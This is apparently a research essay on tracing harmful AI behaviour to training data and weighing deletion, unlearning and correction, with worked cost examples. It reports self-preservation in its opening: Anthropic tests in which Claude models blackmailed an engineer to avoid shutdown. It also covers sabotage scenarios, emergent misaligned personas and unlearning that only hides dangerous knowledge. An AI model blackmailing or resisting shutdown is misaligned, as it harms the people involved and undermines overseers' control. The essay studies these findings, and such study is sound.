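In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads emails revealing that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

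In the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more careful. They considered three explanations for the behavior: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities had generalized badly, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They think the third is largely responsible.

In one experiment, researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under other names than as "Claude", though its rate of misbehavior as "Claude" was still quite high. They infer that the model behaves worse when it plays a character other than the one safety training gave it.

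In another experiment, they trained base models on fictional stories about AIs that follow the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on them made the models less likely to misbehave in the tests. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

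Anthropic's shorter public version, *Teaching Claude why*, adds a test of post-training. The company ran a scaled-down form of its post-training on a smaller model, and misbehavior fell slightly before leveling off. If this training had been rewarding blackmail, misbehavior should have risen.

This is reasonable evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second. The reduced run concentrated on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning experiments used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so neither shows what large amounts of training on coding or autonomous work would do.

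Of the five claims about where a behavior comes from, the name test bears on elicitation, because changing the prompt seems to bring out a different character. It doesn't identify the text that taught the model this character. The added stories are sufficient to reduce blackmail, but this doesn't show that science fiction is sufficient to cause it, just as a tablet that lowers blood pressure doesn't show what raised it. The experiments added good stories without removing bad ones, so they don't show whether the bad ones were necessary. Anthropic also doesn't identify particular documents, so there is no match of words or content to assess.

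Science fiction remains a plausible source of the behavior, but Google DeepMind found that blackmail in Gemini depended heavily on who had written the fine-tuning responses. A developer who filtered only the pretraining data might therefore leave an important cause in place. Tice and colleagues came closest to a direct test by training a model on filtered data, but their models were too weak for tests that involve reading emails and taking actions.

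### From persona features to web pages

Another approach starts with the model's internal features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders on four open-weight models to look for features that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens. They then artificially strengthened promising features in well-behaved models, and about a fifth of those they tried produced misaligned answers. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, normally responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

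To find out where these features might come from, the researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated them. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers used documents that Ai2 had collected for Olmo 3. The ranking therefore shows what kind of content activates the features, but not whether the models trained on those pages.

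Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the documents were enough to cause misalignment. They took 1,000 suitable documents for a feature, cleaned up the formatting, added a matching question to each and fine-tuned the model on them. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case another 32% were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent answers less than 10% of the time. The misalignment rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by randomly chosen documents.

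Both the themes of the documents and the way a text presents them therefore seem to matter. Answers written by a model may be especially effective, or the web pages may be a poor fit for the model's question-and-answer format. The researchers can't yet tell which explanation is right. They suggest that pretraining creates the persona and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant.

The failure with human-written pages doesn't rule them out as a source of the behavior, because fine-tuning a finished chat model on 1,000 web documents is very different from pretraining on billions of them. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational and say that the direct test, filtering or adding such documents during pretraining or midtraining, was beyond their budget.

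### Data that sets the pace

Researchers can run that test on small models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced individual parts of a model to pretraining text and then repeated part of the training. They focused on induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs. Dalloway" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs."

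Their score is an influence function restricted to one head's parameters, and the behavior it measures is how well that head performs its function. For four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the researchers scored all the text from the part of training in which the heads form.

Ignoring up to 10% of the text, chosen by these scores, delayed or suppressed the formation of the heads, while repeating the same text made them form sooner. Ignoring or repeating randomly chosen text had little effect. The top-ranked text included database entries, repetitive computer code and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". A search for the words that a model copies with these heads would be unlikely to find this text.

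Removing the high-scoring text delayed the heads but didn't prevent them from forming. With further training, they reached similar strength whether the researchers had removed or repeated that text. In one test, the heads kept developing even when training ignored 95% of the examples in the chosen period.

If removing some pages lowers the harmful rate measured halfway through pretraining, a developer could easily misread the result. The removal may only have delayed the behavior, so it makes sense to measure the rate again at the end of training. These experiments used tiny models and tested a skill that can be learned from nearly any text, so a harmful habit with fewer sources might not catch up in the same way.

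### When pretraining again costs too much

Unlearning is a tempting substitute. It changes a finished model with the aim of making it behave as if it had never trained on certain data. If U(θ, *S*) is the model after unlearning the documents *S*, the developer can measure

B(θ) − B(U(θ, *S*))

where B(θ) is the harmful rate of the original model. What the developer wants to know is the removal effect. The two agree only if the unlearned model behaves like a model that trained without *S*.

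O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the pretraining data with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains small added components to scramble a model's internal activations on dangerous text while preserving them on harmless text. The two approaches did about equally well in direct tests of dangerous knowledge. From these tests alone, a developer might conclude that unlearning had the same effect as removing the text.

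Further training showed, however, that circuit breaking had mostly hidden the model's dangerous knowledge. A little fine-tuning on biology papers restored it, and so did fine-tuning even on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from Wikipedia, and they still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text.

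Circuit breaking also damaged the model's ability to find answers in the prompt, which filtering the training data leaves intact. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, models trained on filtered data could usually find it. The circuit-broken model did much worse, because the method disrupts its handling of the whole subject.

An unlearning test can therefore overstate or understate a document's influence. Unlearning the wellness blog might make the model answer badly whenever a patient mentions blood pressure, so the rate of harmful advice would fall even if the blog had not contributed to it. Or the model might stop producing the blog's sentences but keep giving the same advice in other words, even though training without the blog would have prevented that advice.

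Unlearning is still useful for choosing which documents to examine with a test that takes more compute. It needs the same controls as retraining, including a random set of health pages. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on unrelated text is another good check, because if the bad advice comes back, unlearning had only suppressed it.

O'Brien and colleagues have released models trained with and without the biology text, partly so that others can study unlearning. A researcher can apply a new unlearning method to the model trained with the text and see how closely the result resembles the model trained without it. If the method fails this comparison at 6.9 billion parameters, there is little reason to trust it on a larger model.

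Adding documents near the end of pretraining is another option that takes little compute. Tice and colleagues continued training their baseline on one billion tokens, half of them from documents about AI behavior. Bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 74%, and good ones lowered it to 1%. Such an experiment can show that text is sufficient to shift a behavior, but not that the original model's behavior depended on it. It can also get the direction of the effect wrong. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples only at the end did worse than the baseline, at 46%, whereas the model trained on them throughout did better.

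## How strong the evidence must be before data is removed

The investigator's case for removing the wellness blog begins with a word-for-word match. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The model's output matches the document.
2. The document affected the harmful behavior.
3. Removing the document, and others like it, would weaken the behavior.
4. It would do so more than removing an equal amount of random data.
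5. The gain would exceed the loss.
6. No other change to the data would do better.

If all of these are true, the developer should remove the documents.

### From a match to an effect

A text search can show whether the output matches a document, but the result is weak evidence of where the behavior came from. A document in which a nurse quotes the bad advice as a myth matches as well as the blog that gives the advice. The method also fails when the output and the training data share no words, as when a model acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

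Influence functions and gradient scores are evidence about whether the document affected the behavior, but different methods select different data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares a gradient filter with a language-model judge, each of which removed 20% of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three math datasets, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. The paper takes this spread as a sign that the gradient filter detects something beyond surface content. That may be right, but a bias toward long or short examples would also produce uneven rates.

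Retraining without the documents tests whether removing them would weaken the behavior. Removal can fail even if every deleted document is bad. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of its answers were misaligned. Deleting a random quarter of the 6,849 pieces of bad advice lowered the rate to 26.8%, a drop too small to clearly distinguish from no change with three runs per condition. Deleting half lowered it only to 26.3%. To work, removal therefore has to cover nearly every document with the same effect, and a search for shared words can't define that group.

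Comparing an investigator's method with random removal shows whether the method helped to choose the data. No method helped for six of the seven habits that Rosser and Lee traced. But the chosen data may still contribute to the behavior even if removing it works no better than random removal. If all the wellness blogs give equally bad advice, removing the ones whose wording matches the harmful output will work no better than removing other wellness blogs at random, yet removing all of them might end the behavior.

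### When bad data turns out to be useful

To find out whether removing data does more good than harm, a developer has to test everything else the model does, including how well it responds to later safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They trained other versions on the same amount of clean text plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

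They tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a trait as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for one set of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
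| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made every treatment more effective. Li and colleagues think a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else. In support of this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from a model's activations slightly more accurately when its training data included 4chan posts.

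The bottom row exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. It made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and did much less damage. On a second set of prompts, though, the two models did about equally well at the stronger settings when the damage was similar. The gain from supervised fine-tuning was under two points. With strong steering, deliberate attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

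The experiment is good evidence that removing toxic text can make toxicity harder to control later, at least in a small model. It compared almost no toxic text with a great deal of it, so it doesn't show that deleting a few bad pages does any harm. Toxicity after steering also rose again once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data.

This result is part of the basis for O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between tendencies and precise facts. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a related worry in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer other ones. When they had removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. When they had removed only the medical tokens, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an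 unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

Rathi and Radford don't think this contradicts the results on toxicity. Their models only had to recognize unfamiliar words, whereas a toxic remark can consist entirely of familiar ones. So the drawbacks of removing data depend on what the developer removes and how precisely.

Their filtered models still answered medical questions, sometimes fluently and wrongly. One listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. In the blood-pressure case, a developer who removed most writing about medication to stop bad advice might end up with more bad advice. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that large deletions may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

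### Correcting instead of deleting

A replacement test shows whether correcting the data would work better than deleting it, and for bad advice it often would. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad medical answers with correct ones, misalignment fell to 19.5%, compared with 26.8% when the same answers were deleted. Replacing half lowered it to 14.1%, compared with 26.3% for deleting half. Correction also improved the model's answers to new medical questions more than deletion did.

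In a smaller test, rewording bad answers while keeping their advice had no clear benefit, so new wording alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Deleting the quarter and adding correct answers to an equal number of new medical questions gave a rate of 23.1%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from adding correct medical answers, whatever the question, and the rest seems to come from correcting the original answers.

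This fits the results of swapping labels in OLMo 2's preference data and of rewriting responses to change how often models abstain. In pretraining, the examples of well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added also helped more than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. But adding the examples lowered the model's average score on seven tests of ability after post-training to 45%, compared with 48% for the filtered model and 49% for the baseline.

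*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes adding reflections on safety during pretraining. Models that had these reflections in both pretraining and post-training recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models that had them only in post-training. This result supports adding reflections early, but it doesn't show whether they work better than removing data.

Correcting training data makes most sense when a right answer exists. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about making a biological weapon has no good answer to replace the dangerous one with.

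### What each decision requires

The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) argued in *The Environment and Disease* that the decisive question is whether changing a suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. The removal effect measures this for training data.

Hill also thought the evidence needed depends on the action. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence and replace a probably carcinogenic industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a household fuel they liked. The same approach works for deciding whether to remove training data.

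| Decision | Cost of being wrong | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a document | A few minutes of reading | A text match or a high score from any method |
| Drop a few cheap examples from the next training run | Very little, if similar useful text remains | A match or score, and a reader who agrees that the text is bad |
| Delete a whole source | Lost knowledge, and perhaps less effective safety training | A retraining test against random removal, with broad tests of the model's other behavior |
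| Retrain a released model | A large bill and possibly new faults | Repeated tests that show a worthwhile reduction, and a comparison with correcting the model |
| Publicly blame a source | An unfair accusation and a false explanation that others repeat | Repeated removal tests on the same or a very similar model, with comparable sources as controls |

Reading examples one at a time may also miss data that causes misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can become misaligned after fine-tuning on data that was acceptable in its original context.

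Blaming a source requires the most proof because it is a factual claim about someone else's work. Hill insisted that the stakes should affect what people do, not how they judge the evidence. A developer could reasonably delete a source that has a 30% chance of having contributed to the behavior, but a public claim that it was the cause would probably be false. Naming the nurse as the origin of dangerous advice would be a serious injustice, whereas dropping her page would do almost no harm.

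### Removing data as a precaution

There is a good case for removing some data without a causal test. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives the example of an unimportant food additive, which a regulator may ban on weak evidence. A single blog page is even easier to do without, and measuring its effect would take far more effort than the page is worth.

Redundancy strengthens the case for removing data without causal proof against each document. Removing any one of the 100 interchangeable stories about throwing away tablets may change little, so a developer who demanded such proof for each story would keep them all. Large deletions can also do less harm than expected. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering with their word list had small side effects, and concluded that developers more often filter too little than too much.

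Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, agree that a lack of proof doesn't justify doing nothing, since keeping things as they are is also a decision. But they criticize rules that restrict something until it is proven safe, because such rules merely reverse the default and still ignore the probabilities and costs. They find Hill's choice of example ironic because Bendectin, a popular morning sickness drug, left the market and was later vindicated.

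Precaution is enough reason to remove a few pages that someone has read and judged to be bad. It is a weaker reason for larger deletions, because the loss of data is no longer negligible. The developer still has to measure the rate of harmful behavior afterward, since the deletion may not have fixed anything.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a collection of wellness blogs contributes to the bad advice about medication. If it does, removing it would lower the rate of harmful answers by 4 percentage points. The developer values each point of reduction at $500,000, including the avoided harm to patients. Removal would also lose useful health writing worth $100,000, and retraining would cost $400,000.

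expected gain = 0.3 × 4 × $500,000 − $100,000 − $400,000 = $100,000

Removing data is worthwhile if the probability that it caused the harmful behavior is above 25%. The threshold falls to 5% if the developer is about to train a new model anyway, because removal then doesn't require an extra training run.

In the earlier example of a common piece of bad advice, a word-for-word match raised the probability that the blog had contributed to the behavior from 9% to 10%. If the same figures apply to the collection, the developer should leave it out of the next model's training data but not retrain the current model to remove its influence, whether or not there is a match.

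Correcting the model with further training may be better still. Suppose that a short round of training on sound answers costs $50,000 and lowers the harmful rate by 2 points, wherever the bad advice came from. Its gain is $950,000, so removal would be better only if the developer were more than 72.5% sure that the blogs matter. In an experiment by Epifano, briefly training an already misaligned model on corrected medical answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat.

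### Whether to pay for a pilot

The developer could first run a pilot, which trains a smaller model with and without the blogs. Suppose that the pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the blogs matter. In 100 cases like this one, the blogs matter in 30, and the pilot correctly implicates them in 24 of those. It also wrongly implicates them in 14 of the other 70. Removing the blogs only in those 38 cases gives an average gain of

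(24 × $2,000,000 − 38 × $500,000) / 100 = $290,000

This is $190,000 better than removing them without a pilot, so the developer should pay up to that amount for one. The pilot's value depends heavily on how sure the developer is beforehand.

| Probability that the blogs matter | Best choice without a pilot | Most that a pilot is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep them | $0 |
| 10% | Keep them | $30,000 |
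| 30% | Remove them and retrain | $190,000 |
| 50% | Remove them and retrain | $50,000 |
| 70% | Remove them and retrain | $0 |

A pilot is not worth running when the probability that the data caused the behavior is 5% or 70%, because neither result would change the decision. It is also not worth running at 30% if the developer is about to train a new model anyway, because even a negative result would leave the probability at nearly 10%, above the 5% threshold for removal.

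An accuracy of 80% is realistic for some questions. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections was better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also finds that the choice of data affects the losses of small and large models similarly, though the agreement depends on the test text and the size of the small model. But Magnusson and colleagues judged the collections by multiple-choice tests, and on some of those tests the small models' results were poor predictors. A small model may not give coherent medical advice, and then a pilot can't show whether the blogs make that advice worse.

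The pilot's settings can also reverse its result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a web collection and found that a slightly larger step size changed which one looked better. They explain this with the effect of a single training step on the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ −η (*g*ₜₑₛₜ · *g*) + ½ η² *g*ᵀ H *g*

Here *g* and *g*ₜₑₛₜ are the gradients of the training and test losses, H is the curvature of the test loss, and η is the step size. Suppose that *g*ₜₑₛₜ · *g* is 3 for dataset A and 2 for dataset B, and that *g*ᵀ H *g* is 40 for A and 10 for B. With a step size of 0.01, A lowers the test loss by 0.028 and B by 0.0195. With a step size of 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B now lowers it more than A does.

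Wang and colleagues recommend a tiny step size for pilot runs. When they ranked 23 datasets by the loss of a 125-million-parameter model trained this way, the order nearly matched the one from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model, with a correlation above 0.95. A tiny step size may not suit a pilot that measures harmful behavior instead of loss, because a model that has barely learned from bad advice may show no broad misalignment.

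A pilot on a small model can also underestimate the effect of removing data from a larger one. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Paulo and colleagues found that the most damaging examples differ from model to model, so for harmful advice a pilot could either overestimate or underestimate the effect.

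If the suspect data is in the fine-tuning set, the developer can avoid most of these problems by repeating the fine-tuning on the actual model. For pretraining data, running the pilot at two sizes would at least show whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale.
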